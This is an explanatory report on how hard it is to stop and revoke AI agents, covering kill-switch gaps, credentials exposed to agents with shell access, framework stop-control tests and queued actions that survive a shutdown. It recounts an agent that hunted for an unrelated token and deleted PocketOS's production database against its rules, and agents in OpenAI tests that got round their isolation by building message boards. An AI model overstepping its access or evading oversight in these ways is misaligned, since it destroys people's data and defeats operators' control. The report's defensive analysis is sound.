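The controls that companies sell or build into their services often cover less than their names suggest. Okta's product page says that its kill switch for AI agents can "instantly revoke rogue agents". But Okta's support page, as of June 2026, describes a manual process with three steps:

1. Disable the agent's record.
2. Disable the application linked to it.
3. Disable the authorization server associated with it.

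These steps prevent the agent from obtaining new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire or an administrator explicitly revokes them. Completing only the first step, deactivating the record, does even less because it doesn't affect the agent's credentials or linked applications, according to Okta's help pages. Nothing triggers the switch automatically. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the manual steps.

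Another product has a similar gap. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* describes a "permanent kill switch" that irreversibly stops an agent from delegating, but tokens the agent already has keep working until they expire.

Buildkite, whose software builds and tests code, gives administrators a button that revokes an organization's existing OAuth tokens during a security incident. It covers both access and refresh tokens, and the revocation runs in the background, so it may not finish at once. According to Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*, it leaves these untouched:

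- Personal API access tokens
- Agent tokens, which Buildkite issues to the programs that run builds
- Browser sessions
- OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token
- Access to other organizations
- Authorizations that users give after the administrator confirms the revocation

An AI agent that connects through Buildkite's remote MCP server would lose access, but the same agent would keep it if its developer had given it a personal API token instead. An administrator who wants to stop a particular agent therefore needs to know which credentials it holds before pressing the button.

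An administrator may hesitate to use a switch that disconnects everybody. GitHub's emergency controls used to act on all of a user's credentials at once. Since August 2026, administrators can choose one type, such as personal access tokens or the keys that programs use to log in, according to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026). This is less disruptive, but it won't stop an attacker who holds another type of credential.

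Revoking an agent's tokens also leaves its registration in place. South warns that a compromised agent may keep the trust relationships it had with other services, and recommends removing an agent's identity from every connected system when the organization no longer needs the agent. Deleting the agent in one system may not remove it from the others. According to Okta, when an administrator deletes an agent in Okta, it remains in the application it came from.

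### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, a chatbot owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies used Drift to talk to potential customers on their websites and connected it to their Salesforce records. Salesloft's investigation found that the attackers had entered Drift's cloud systems and taken the tokens these companies had issued to it.

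Google's security researchers reported that the thefts from Salesforce accounts began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. They said more than 700 organizations may have been affected. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

The revocation came twelve days after the first known theft. Another hour to reach every server would have lengthened the exposure by about a third of one percent. Nearly all the delay came before the revocation. Each customer's own records showed a familiar application using a valid token, which probably made the thefts harder to notice.

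The revocation also covered only one of the services Drift could reach. On 28 August Google announced that the attackers had stolen tokens for other services too, and had used some on 9 August to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked the tokens for Drift's email connection and advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as compromised.

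Some of the stolen records contained passwords and keys for other systems, which revoking Drift's tokens could not disable. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, searched the data taken from its support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens. It had seen no suspicious use of them, but it replaced them all because they were no longer secret.

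## How operating-system access exposes tokens

The tokens that Cloudflare had to replace were in support records that thieves had copied. People also leave tokens in files on their own computers, and an agent with a shell can usually read those files. Someone who gives an agent operating-system access may therefore also give it access to several online services without choosing the scopes.

### What a shell can reach

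An agent that runs under its user's account can read nearly everything the user's other programs can read, usually including credentials stored in several places.

| Where the credential is | How the agent could use it |
|---|---|
| Configuration file | Open the file and copy the token |
| Environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts | Print the variable |
| Saved login of a command-line tool | Run the tool, which signs in by itself |
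| Browser session | Copy the cookies, or control the browser |

An agent can sometimes use a credential without seeing it. A command-line tool may keep its token in encrypted storage, but when the agent runs the tool, it will still decrypt the token and make the call. Encryption protects the token if someone steals the disk, but it does much less against a program running under an account that can decrypt it.

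Taking away the shell can matter more than restricting the agent's other tools. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes an agent might produce, such as reading a credentials file, and identifies which ones three coding agents could produce in each of their modes. OpenCode's planning mode blocks its usual file-editing tool but keeps the shell. In that mode, OpenCode could produce 537 of the outcomes, the same number as in its normal mode. Google's Gemini CLI removes the shell in its planning mode, which reduced the number from 552 to 76.

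These figures count possible outcomes without weighting them by severity or likelihood. Approval prompts made little difference to the total. Codex could produce 597 outcomes when it had to ask for some approvals and all 599 with full access. With the prompts, however, 279 of the 597 needed the consent of the user or a reviewing model.

### Effective authority and the revocation count

An agent's effective authority is everything it can do with its own permissions and with any credentials it can use. Some credentials can create others, so the definition has to include those as well:

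```
effective authority = the agent's own permissions
                    + permissions of every credential it can use
                    + permissions of every credential it can create
                      with those, and so on
```

Suppose Build A, the version of the mailbox assistant on the user's home computer, can use three stored credentials: a login for a code-hosting service, a browser session for the mailbox, and a key for a cloud account. The cloud key can create new keys, and the agent has used it to make two.

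```
shell account --> code-hosting login
              --> mailbox session
              --> cloud key --> new key 1
                            --> new key 2
```

Cutting the agent off completely takes six steps. The user has to withdraw its shell access, revoke the three stored credentials and revoke the two new keys. With *n* new keys, it takes 4 + *n* steps, and the agent determines *n*. Build B, which runs on a remote server with a single token and no shell, needs one revocation, provided the mail service cancels its access and refresh tokens together.

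The order of the six steps matters. The user should end the agent's shell access first. Otherwise, if the user revokes the credentials and signs in to the mailbox again, the agent can use the new session too. The user should revoke the original cloud key next, in case the agent has copied it to another computer. If the user deletes new key 1 while the original still works, anyone with the original can create another key.

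The new keys often belong to the cloud account and keep working after the key used to create them is gone. If they can also be used to create keys, deleting them one at a time may never remove them all. The user then has to block key creation for the whole account, or suspend the account, before deleting any keys. The user also has to look for new keys in the cloud service's records, because the agent's computer may hold no trace of them.

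A credential can keep working after it has been replaced. In October 2026, attackers stole secrets from Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, advised customers who had stored passwords on Railway for databases at another company, Prisma. Changing the password stored on Railway or creating a new one leaves the old one valid at Prisma. Even Prisma's command for rotating a password may leave the old one working. The customer has to delete the old credential and then try it to check that it fails. Deleting it doesn't end database sessions that are already open.

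### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

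The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk hosted by Railway. It had no token for this, so it searched for one and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

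The volume held the production database. It also held the backups that PocketOS relied on, because Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice it and use a stop control.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor's own instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When asked afterward to explain the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises treating details from the chatbot skeptically. A model can produce a plausible explanation of an action without a reliable record of why it took it, so the request and the missing volume are much better evidence than the agent's account.

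Some people on social media blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. Both sides have a point, because nobody at PocketOS meant to let the agent manage production, but it effectively had the token's authority as soon as it could read the file.

### Railway's account

Railway agreed with most of this. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, confirmed that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the API had no such delay.

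At least one Railway employee already knew that deletions through the API and the website worked differently. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same API call. In the help thread (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*), the employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

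Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that every one was "effectively root", meaning it had an administrator's powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but PocketOS had one covering its whole account, and acknowledged that Railway hadn't made the choice clear.

Railway's documentation from October 2026 partly supports each of them. Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace, or one environment in one project. A token for staging alone should not have been able to reach the production volume, so Abdelwahab is right that a safer choice existed. But all three types limit only where a token works, not which kinds of operation it can perform, such as managing domains. If PocketOS needed to change the domains of its production services, even the narrowest suitable token could presumably have deleted the production volume.

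### What data PocketOS recovered

Reports differ on whether PocketOS lost its data for good, mainly because they cover different days. On the Saturday, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

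On Monday 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes the post and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab also wrote that the customer had all its data again.

Techzine, however, reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the data from recent months. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, mentions "significant data loss". Both descriptions fit the weekend before the recovery. The later accounts are more reliable because both companies confirmed that Railway had recovered the data. No outsider seems to have checked Railway's claim that nothing was missing.

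The backups looked lost because the API call had also removed them from view. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case a data center fails, but doesn't specify which copy Railway restored. PocketOS was still lucky, because eleven days earlier Railway had told another customer that such a deletion was permanent.

### Three separate failures

The deletion needed a secret the agent could read, a token with too much authority, and a destructive call that took effect immediately. Fixing any one of these would probably have saved the database.

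| Failure | Fix | Likely result with only this fix |
|---|---|---|
| A readable secret | PocketOS keeps the token where the agent can't use it | The agent can't call Railway, unless it finds another token |
| An over-wide token | PocketOS uses a token for staging only, or Railway offers one for domains only | Railway rejects the request |
| No delay | Railway holds the volume for 48 hours | The database may go offline, but PocketOS can restore it |

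A sandbox that hid the file would have fixed the first failure. A list of forbidden commands probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent used `curl`, an ordinary program for sending web requests.

Railway added the missing delay within days. Its API now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours and also delays deleting their backups. This also protects people who make the same mistake by hand. The delay can cause a little confusion. In a help thread from August (meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*), a customer saw deleted volumes still listed, assumed the deletions had failed, and kept repeating them. An agent could easily make the same assumption and try a more drastic method.

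The delay in Railway's fix applies only to deleting a volume, so the first two failures still matter. An agent that finds the database's password can connect and erase every record while leaving the volume in place.

### Moving secrets off the machine

The simplest way to fix the first failure is to leave no long-lived tokens on any computer where an agent has a shell. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's remote MCP server, which gives agents a fixed set of tools for managing projects. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may access, and the agent's software receives a short-lived token.

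An agent can still misuse these predefined tools, so Abdelwahab's claim that with them "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. The agent's software also has to keep the short-lived token somewhere, perhaps in memory, and a shell running under the same account may be able to read it. If an old token remains in a forgotten file, the agent can use it to bypass the MCP server.

Developers can also keep secrets on the hosting platform. Railway offers "sealed" variables, which nobody can read back through its website or API. The platform still supplies their values to the running application, so an agent that can change and deploy the application's code could add a line that sends a value elsewhere.

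Attackers have stolen tokens this way without an AI agent. In September 2025, the Python Package Index (PyPI, 2025) reported that attackers had altered automated workflows on GitHub to send stored PyPI publishing tokens to outside servers. GitHub passes stored secrets to the workflows when they run, so the attackers didn't have to break into its secret storage. PyPI invalidated the affected tokens and found no sign that anyone had used them on its service.

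Moving secrets to a platform also puts many customers' secrets in one place. Railway's attackers broke in on 20 October 2026 through an unknown flaw in the systems that build customers' software, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. They then followed a chain of credentials much like the one in Build A's graph:

1. They read files on a build server and found a credential meant for tasks such as uploading finished software.
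2. An internal system accepted that credential for more than its intended purpose, which gave them a copy of Railway's source code.
3. In the code, they found a configuration mistake that led them to a machine holding another credential.
4. That credential could decrypt customers' stored variables.

Railway removed the attackers after about 26 hours, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent*. By then they had decrypted variables from as many as 100,000 workspaces, and thieves used stolen keys to run up about $740,000 in AI charges. The first two steps repeated two of the PocketOS failures, a readable secret and a credential with too much authority, both of which Railway had advised its customers about.

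When protection is off by default, secrets stay exposed unless customers turn it on. In April 2026, intruders with internal access to Vercel, another hosting company, could read any credential that a customer had not marked as sensitive, according to the security company Trend Micro.

### Hardware-held keys and workload identity

A security chip or USB security key can hold a private key that no program can copy. To prove its identity to a service, a program asks the device to sign a message, and the service checks the signature. This makes revocation simpler, because even an agent that can read every file on the computer can't keep using the private key after it loses access to the computer.

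However, while the agent has a shell, it can request signatures from the device just as the user's programs can. Some devices sign only when a person touches them, so the agent can't use them silently. But frequent touches become routine, just as frequent approval prompts do, and many devices have no screen to show what they are signing. The method also works only with services that accept signed proofs. If a service checks one signature and then issues an ordinary bearer token, the agent can copy that token.

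With workload identity, a program can prove what it is without a stored secret. The platform running the program confirms its identity to another service, which trusts the platform and issues a short-lived credential. PyPI supports this for publishing, so a project's build workflow can get a temporary token each time it runs. An attacker who copies that token has only a short time to use it.

GoCardless, a payments company, uses a similar arrangement to control who can read its secrets. Wheatley explains in *Incident review* that the company's applications identify themselves to a secret store called Vault through Kubernetes, the system that runs them. Each application can read only its own secrets, and engineers can add secrets but can't read them back.

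Workload identity identifies the program, and an agent with a shell inside that program's container usually has the same identity. GoCardless's rules would keep such an agent away from other applications' secrets, but not from the secrets of the application it runs in. The rules also have to be configured correctly. The configuration mistake in Railway's source code was in a rule of this kind, and it let the attackers obtain temporary cloud credentials.

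### Credential brokers

A credential broker makes calls for the agent, so the agent has no secret to copy. Zhou and Zhang describe two research designs, MiniScope and SUDP. MiniScope passes on an agent's requests during a session without revealing a reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves a standard description of one operation. A custodian that holds the credentials then checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation.

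A broker could have made up for the missing scope in the PocketOS case. It would have held the Railway token, allowed requests to add or remove domains, and refused everything else, including the request to delete a volume. It would have had to read the content of each request, because Railway's API receives both kinds of request at the same web address, and a network proxy that checks only addresses couldn't tell them apart.

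An agent could still misuse the calls that the broker permits. If it were allowed to remove domains, it could remove the one that rental companies use to reach PocketOS, and their staff could not open the software even though the database was intact. If PocketOS had configured the broker to permit volume deletion, perhaps for clearing old test data, the broker could have deleted the production volume as quickly as Railway did. The designer has to choose the permitted calls, and for some calls the permitted arguments, as carefully as the scope of a token.

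For Build A, a broker could reduce the revocation count considerably. If it held the credentials for the mailbox, code-hosting service and cloud account, the user could turn off the agent's access to all three in one step. This works only under certain conditions:

- No other copies of the credentials remain on the computer.
- The broker refuses any call that creates a key or returns a secret.
- The broker runs under an account the agent can't use, or on another machine. Otherwise, the agent may be able to read the broker's files.

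The agent must also identify itself to the broker, often with a token that other programs running under its account could copy. That token is much less dangerous than the three credentials it replaces because it works only at the broker, where the user can revoke it.

A broker that serves many agents is an attractive target. If attackers take it over, as attackers took over Railway's variable store, the operator can't rely on turning agents off at the broker. Someone has to revoke every credential the broker held, each at the service that issued it, and look for new keys the attackers made.

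A broker is also a single point of failure, as Vault was for GoCardless. The company had a full outage of 22 minutes on 25 October 2020 because Vault was using an expired security certificate. GoCardless's systems had renewed the certificate in time, but Vault hadn't loaded the new one. The applications already had their secrets and could have kept working, but the helper program that supplied those secrets also had to renew its access to Vault regularly, and it shut down its application when a renewal failed. Within nine minutes of the certificate's expiry, all requests to the company's API were failing.

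GoCardless responded by changing the helper to supply secrets at startup and then leave the application alone. A broker has no equivalent fix, because the agent never receives the secret. An operator could run a second broker to reduce outages, but it would need the same credentials, which would give attackers another place to steal them from.

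## Actions that still take effect after a stop

After a user kills all of an agent's processes and revokes every credential it could use, the agent can't make new requests, but some of its earlier ones may not have taken effect yet. Programs on other computers may be holding those requests, and may carry them out without checking whether the agent still has permission or is even running.

| What remains | Why killing the agent doesn't stop it | Why revoking the token may not stop it |
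|---|---|---|
| Job in a queue | Another program carries it out | The queue checked the token when it accepted the job |
| Timer or scheduled job | The scheduler starts it | The job may run under an account of its own |
| Sub-agent on another computer | It is a separate process | It may hold its own token |
| Reservation | The service keeps it | The service may confirm it without a second check |
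| Request a service has accepted | The service is already working on it | The service has finished checking the token |

### One queued message

Zhu and Wang describe a queued message that turns a reservation into a completed action after a shutdown. The same thing could happen to Build B, the version of the mailbox assistant that runs on a remote server, in a hypothetical case where its user also gave it a token for a travel service.

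1. At 10:00, the agent reads a conference invitation and asks the travel service to reserve a hotel room. The service checks the token and holds the room for half an hour.
2. The agent then sends the message "confirm reservation 812" to the service's queue. The queue checks the token, saves the message to disk and reports that it has accepted it.
3. At 10:02, the user notices the reservation and orders a stop. The harness asks the travel service to cancel the task, receives an acknowledgment and exits. The user revokes the token.
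4. At 10:05, a worker (a program that carries out jobs from the queue) picks up the message. It uses the travel service's own credential, so the hotel accepts the confirmation and charges the user's card.

Everything the user saw at 10:02 was accurate. The harness had exited, the token no longer worked, and the service had acknowledged the cancellation, but none of this removed the message from the queue. Until 10:05, someone could have prevented the charge by deleting the message or releasing the room.

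The charge is this booking's commit point, Khan's (2026) term in *Stop Means Stop* for the point after which the tool that performed an action can no longer undo it on its own. A stop can prevent an action only before its commit point, which may come long after the agent's last request.

### Why cancellation is only a request

The harness in the example sent the travel service a cancellation request. But the protocols that agents use for this don't require the recipient to stop before acknowledging the request.

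Cancellation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol's draft page on cancellation describes it as a notification that a request "should be terminated". According to the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the harness should cancel a request that takes too long and stop waiting for the reply. Over a web connection, the harness cancels by closing the stream on which it expected the reply, so it may never learn whether the server stopped in time or finished the action.

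Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines an extension for longer jobs. The server returns a handle instead of a result, and the harness uses the handle to check on the task or ask the server to cancel it. Zhu and Wang note that a cancellation eventually changes the task's recorded state but doesn't prove that all the work behind the task has ended. They similarly describe the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents give tasks to one another, as specifying an attempt to cancel.

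A server often can't guarantee that canceling a task will stop it. It can easily discard a task it hasn't accepted, but after accepting one it may put a job in a queue, and once work begins it may give credentials to other agents. A task that is nearly finished may reach its commit point before the cancellation arrives. The harness should therefore request the task's final state after canceling, and someone should check any important action at the service where it would take effect.

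### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Late actions can also come from the agent's own software. Developers often build a harness with a framework, a library that supplies the agent loop and controls such as approval gates, cancellation and timeouts. Khan tested whether these controls work as their names suggest. Nothing that needs approval should run while someone is considering an action. A rejected action should never run, an approved one should run only once, and nothing more should run after a cancellation or timeout.

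Khan wrote small programs that each tested one control. They used no language model, because Khan was testing how the framework would carry out a given plan. Each program wrote a log entry at the moment its action would have taken effect. Before each test, Khan decided what would count as a failure, such as an entry that appeared after the framework had reported a cancellation.

None of the six frameworks passed every test.

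| Framework | Parallel action ran during an approval pause | Finished action ran again after the pause | Action took effect after cancellation | Action took effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
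| CrewAI | No approval gate to test | Not tested | Yes | The framework reported the timeout only after the action had finished |

The most important failure is that pausing one action for approval doesn't pause other actions in the same step. Suppose an agent plans to delete a thousand old messages and, in the same step, email their senders about the deletion. The framework pauses the deletion until the user approves it, but sends the emails while the user is still reading the request. If the user then rejects the deletion, the senders will already have received the emails. Answering faster wouldn't help, because the framework can't accept an answer until the parallel action finishes.

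Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which actions still take effect during a pause. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the gate, in the same step, took effect. None of the 363 actions after the gate did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions due in a later step. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid this failure by placing the gate before every action that should wait for it.

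Actions ran twice in LangGraph because it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning after the user approves. For example, an email sent before the interruption is sent again. LangGraph's documentation mentions the restart, but a developer who hasn't read that part probably wouldn't expect it.

Whether cancellation worked depended on details that an operator can't see. In Python, most of the frameworks could cancel a tool written to be interruptible, but not the same tool running on a separate thread. In LangGraph.js, which runs on Node.js, even the interruptible version finished its action after the cancellation. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids one form of the problem by not allowing timeouts on tools it can't interrupt.

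Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a different kind of engine that records each completed step so that work can continue after a crash. Temporal didn't repeat finished actions, but it still ran a parallel action during an approval pause. Its documentation includes no guarantee that such a pause will stop parallel actions.

### How often live models trigger the leak

An action can get past an approval gate only if the model requests several actions at once. Khan tested real models on three tasks that had tended to produce such requests, using a LangGraph program with the approval pause on one branch and the important action on another. The action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

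| Model | Leaks in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

Every time a model combined the important action with a harmless one, the important action took effect despite the stop. Khan acknowledges that this follows almost automatically from how LangGraph schedules work. The experiment adds a measure of how often these models produce such plans on tasks chosen for that purpose, and the rate varies greatly between models.

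Ordinary tasks gave a different result. Khan examined 431 turns in which GPT-4o and Claude used tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations that other researchers wrote. Of these, 71 included an action that would change something, and none combined it with a harmless lookup. The models usually gathered information first and then acted one step at a time. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of the 52 turns where it requested any, while Claude never did.

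Khan calls the gap latent because the frameworks permit the failure but the models' behavior usually prevents it. That behavior depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent steps, such as publishing software and announcing it, the model requested both steps together in all 500 runs. A newer model might behave differently, so developers who rely on the model to prevent the failure would have to retest it after every upgrade.

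Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, including a LlamaIndex job that ran to the end after its user canceled it. None describes an action taking effect while someone was still deciding whether to approve it. People may not notice when this happens, but the reports are not evidence that it is common.

### An external gate for actions

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that each tool must ask before it acts. The request identifies the agent's run and the particular action. SoundGate then makes four checks in order:

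1. If someone has canceled the run, refuse the action.
2. If SoundGate has already released the same action, refuse the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides. Otherwise, release it.

The framework may still run branches in parallel or leave a canceled thread working, but the tool doesn't act until SoundGate releases the action. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate in place, none leaked. Harmless lookups don't have to pass through SoundGate, so the agent can keep reading while an email waits for approval.

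On τ-bench, SoundGate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write, in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. It released all 20 legitimate writes that reached it. The test approved every write automatically, so the measured delay excludes the time a person would take to decide.

The check for duplicates works only if a repeated action keeps the same identifier. If the harness creates a new identifier each time it retries an email, SoundGate will treat every attempt as a different email. Developers also have to choose where to require approval in an action with several steps. For example, a payment service may first authorize a charge and later collect the money. If a person approves the authorization but rejects the collection, SoundGate prevents the collection but leaves the authorization in place.

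Like any such gate, SoundGate depends on complete mediation, because a tool that a developer forgot to connect can act without its approval. Khan tested a way to expose this mistake. The operating system blocks every network connection except the one to SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails the first time it tries to reach an outside service. Blocking the network doesn't stop a tool from writing to a file that another program acts on, so the developer has to restrict access to those files separately.

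Tools must also fail closed when SoundGate is unavailable, so an outage stops legitimate work too.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and Khan also built the product it recommends. The framework tests are probably the most dependable part, because they don't involve a model's random choices and other researchers can repeat them without paying to use a model. But they cover particular versions of the frameworks, and the developers may since have fixed some of the failures.

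### Retiring a grant across several services

If SoundGate had released the message to the queue at 10:00, it would have had little effect on the hotel booking. By the time the user ordered the stop, the message had reached the travel service, and SoundGate controls only the agent's tools. Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for stopping work that has spread across several services. The procedure applies to one grant of permission at a time, so work under other grants can continue.

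1. **Retire the grant.** A central ledger gives each grant a version number. To stop the agent, the ledger retires the current version, after which nobody can issue further permissions under it. In the same operation, the ledger fixes the list of services that the agent's work could reach and the list of messages already sent under the grant.
2. **Place a barrier at every service that can still act.** From the moment a service installs its barrier, it refuses any new action under the retired version.
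3. **Account for earlier actions.** Services install their barriers at different times, so some may accept an action after the ledger has retired the grant. Each service has to issue a receipt for every action it accepted before its barrier and had not already closed when the grant was retired.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message on the list must have exactly one recorded outcome. Either a listed service accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired.

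If the hotel had installed its barrier at 10:03, it would have refused the worker's confirmation at 10:05. This works only if the worker identifies the grant each job came from. If the worker presented only the travel service's own credential, the hotel couldn't tell this booking from any other.

The list of messages is necessary because two services can each correctly report that they have no work left and still miss a message between them. The travel service might find no outgoing messages and then send one, and the hotel might check its incoming messages just before that one arrives. Comparing the messages sent with the outcomes recorded reveals the missed message.

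The procedure returns one of three answers. It returns "not stopped" if there is proof of remaining work, even if other information is missing. It returns "cannot tell" if there is no such proof but a service hasn't responded or its records conflict with another service's. It returns "stopped" only when every service has a barrier and has accounted for all its actions and messages.

Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on one computer. In the main comparison, a worker scheduled an action, acknowledged a request to cancel it, and then attempted it anyway. They varied what happened between the scheduling and the attempt.

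| What the operator did | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Canceled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Retired the grant, but placed no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the grant and placed a barrier | 2 | Rejected in both |
| The same, then restarted the ledger | 1 | Rejected |
| The same, with a process that had loaded its records before the stop | 1 | Rejected |

The barrier caused the difference in results. Retiring the grant prevented new permissions but didn't affect an action that the worker had already scheduled. These runs show little more than that the implementation follows its design, because the "actions" were harmless records and no real service was involved.

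The procedure covers only services on the list, so it could return "stopped" while an unregistered service the agent used is still working. A registered service may also have no way to refuse old work or report what it has accepted. In that case the answer should be "cannot tell", possibly indefinitely, because a service that has finished looks the same from outside as one that is about to act. Operators should expect this answer often until more services offer these features.

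An action that committed before the barrier stays in effect even after the agent is "stopped". Zhu and Wang treat reversing it as separate work that needs its own permission.

### Containing one agent's mistakes

An agent can also cause harm after it has been stopped, through information it gave to other agents. Those agents may have valid permissions of their own, so revoking the first agent's grant won't stop them from acting on that information.

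The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to stop activity involving many agents. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, recount that agents in OpenAI's tests, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, turned a shared software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents built another board, and about 700 of them later joined the attack.

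Airlock, Zhan and colleagues' system, deals with a simpler problem, in which agents spread a mistake without trying to evade control. In one test, a planning agent gave a smart-home assistant a schedule with a wrong entry. When an alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, 15 of 81 tasks had typically used the bad schedule and seven wrong lamp commands had gone through, but another 13 could still be prevented.

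Stopping the planner at that point would have prevented none of the 13, because the assistant already had the schedule. Clearing the queue of pending commands would have helped very little. In the researchers' other workflows, agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions by the time of the alert.

Airlock records which agent reads which output. After an alert, it follows these records forward from the faulty output to find every agent and pending action that the mistake could have reached. It can then impose a full quarantine, which pauses all the affected agents, or a selective cut, which leaves them running but withdraws the permissions through which the mistake could lead to a protected action, such as switching on a lamp. Airlock looks for the set of restrictions that interrupts as little healthy work as possible and can still take effect in time.

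Zhan and colleagues compared this with the cancellation controls in A2A over 42 runs with faulty data.

| Control | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Healthy work kept, median |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel every agent | 42 | 0% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective cut | 42 | 100% |

The selective cut looks best in this table, but the work it allows to continue may still contain the mistake. In the smart-home test with the late alert, it blocked the wrong lamp commands but let the assistant keep talking to users, and the assistant gave an average of about 33 answers based on the bad schedule. The researchers had chosen not to protect answers, so an operator who wants them protected would have to add them to the protected actions or use the quarantine.

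Airlock also needs something to raise the alert and identify the faulty output. Every message and action must pass through its software, and agents can't hold credentials. Its central coordinator kept up with about ten agents on three computers, but with 63 agents at 63 simulated sites, its records fell 52 to 91 seconds behind. When overloaded like this, Airlock avoided harmful actions after the alert in only one of 22 runs, though it never wrongly reported that it had contained the mistake.

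### Reversing actions that have taken effect

Someone has to reverse a committed action separately, after stopping both the agent and its queued work. If the user cancels the hotel room while "confirm reservation 812" is still in the queue, the worker may try to book the room again.

Restoring a workflow's memory from a checkpoint does not undo its actions in the outside world. LangGraph can return a workflow to an earlier checkpoint and run it again from there. When Zhan and colleagues used this to recover from faulty data, it prevented further harmful actions but repeated 25 external actions that had already happened.

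**Delayed deletion**, such as Railway's 48-hour hold, protects data only if people notice the deletion and cancel it before the delay ends. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel a deletion it has already scheduled. An operator who kills the agent on Friday evening and doesn't check for pending deletions may lose the data on Sunday.

**Compensating actions** counteract something that a service can't simply undo, for example by refunding a payment or canceling a booking. Database designers have long used this approach, under the name "saga", for long transactions that would otherwise hold up other work. The developer divides the work into steps and writes a compensating action for each. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, usually in reverse order. Khan describes Atomix, a research system that delays the actions it can hold back and compensates for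 the others if the work fails.

A compensating action, such as a refund, is a new action that can itself fail, or happen twice if the software repeats a request after losing the reply. Once the operator revokes the agent's token, the agent no longer has permission to issue the refund, so a person or another program must be able to do it. Even a successful compensating action may not restore the original situation. A hotel may keep a cancellation fee, and sending a correction to a thousand people doesn't make them forget the original email.

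**Backups held elsewhere** help when the data is gone and no deletion delay applies. They have to be on another disk and out of reach of the agent's credentials. PocketOS's usual backups met neither condition. A backup in another data center would be just as vulnerable if the same token could delete it.

Restoring a backup also discards legitimate changes made since the backup, and it can bring back work that someone had already stopped. If the travel service had backed up its queue at 10:01, the copy would contain the message about reservation 812. Whoever restores that copy has to check it for jobs the agent left behind before reconnecting the workers.

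## Choosing an access level for a task

Some of an agent's actions can't be reversed, so whoever sets it up has to decide beforehand what it should be able to do. Narrower access usually limits the damage it can do, but also rules out some tasks and doesn't always make the agent easier to stop.

### Four versions of the mailbox assistant

Suppose a user wants an assistant to sort several years of newsletters and is considering four ways to build it.

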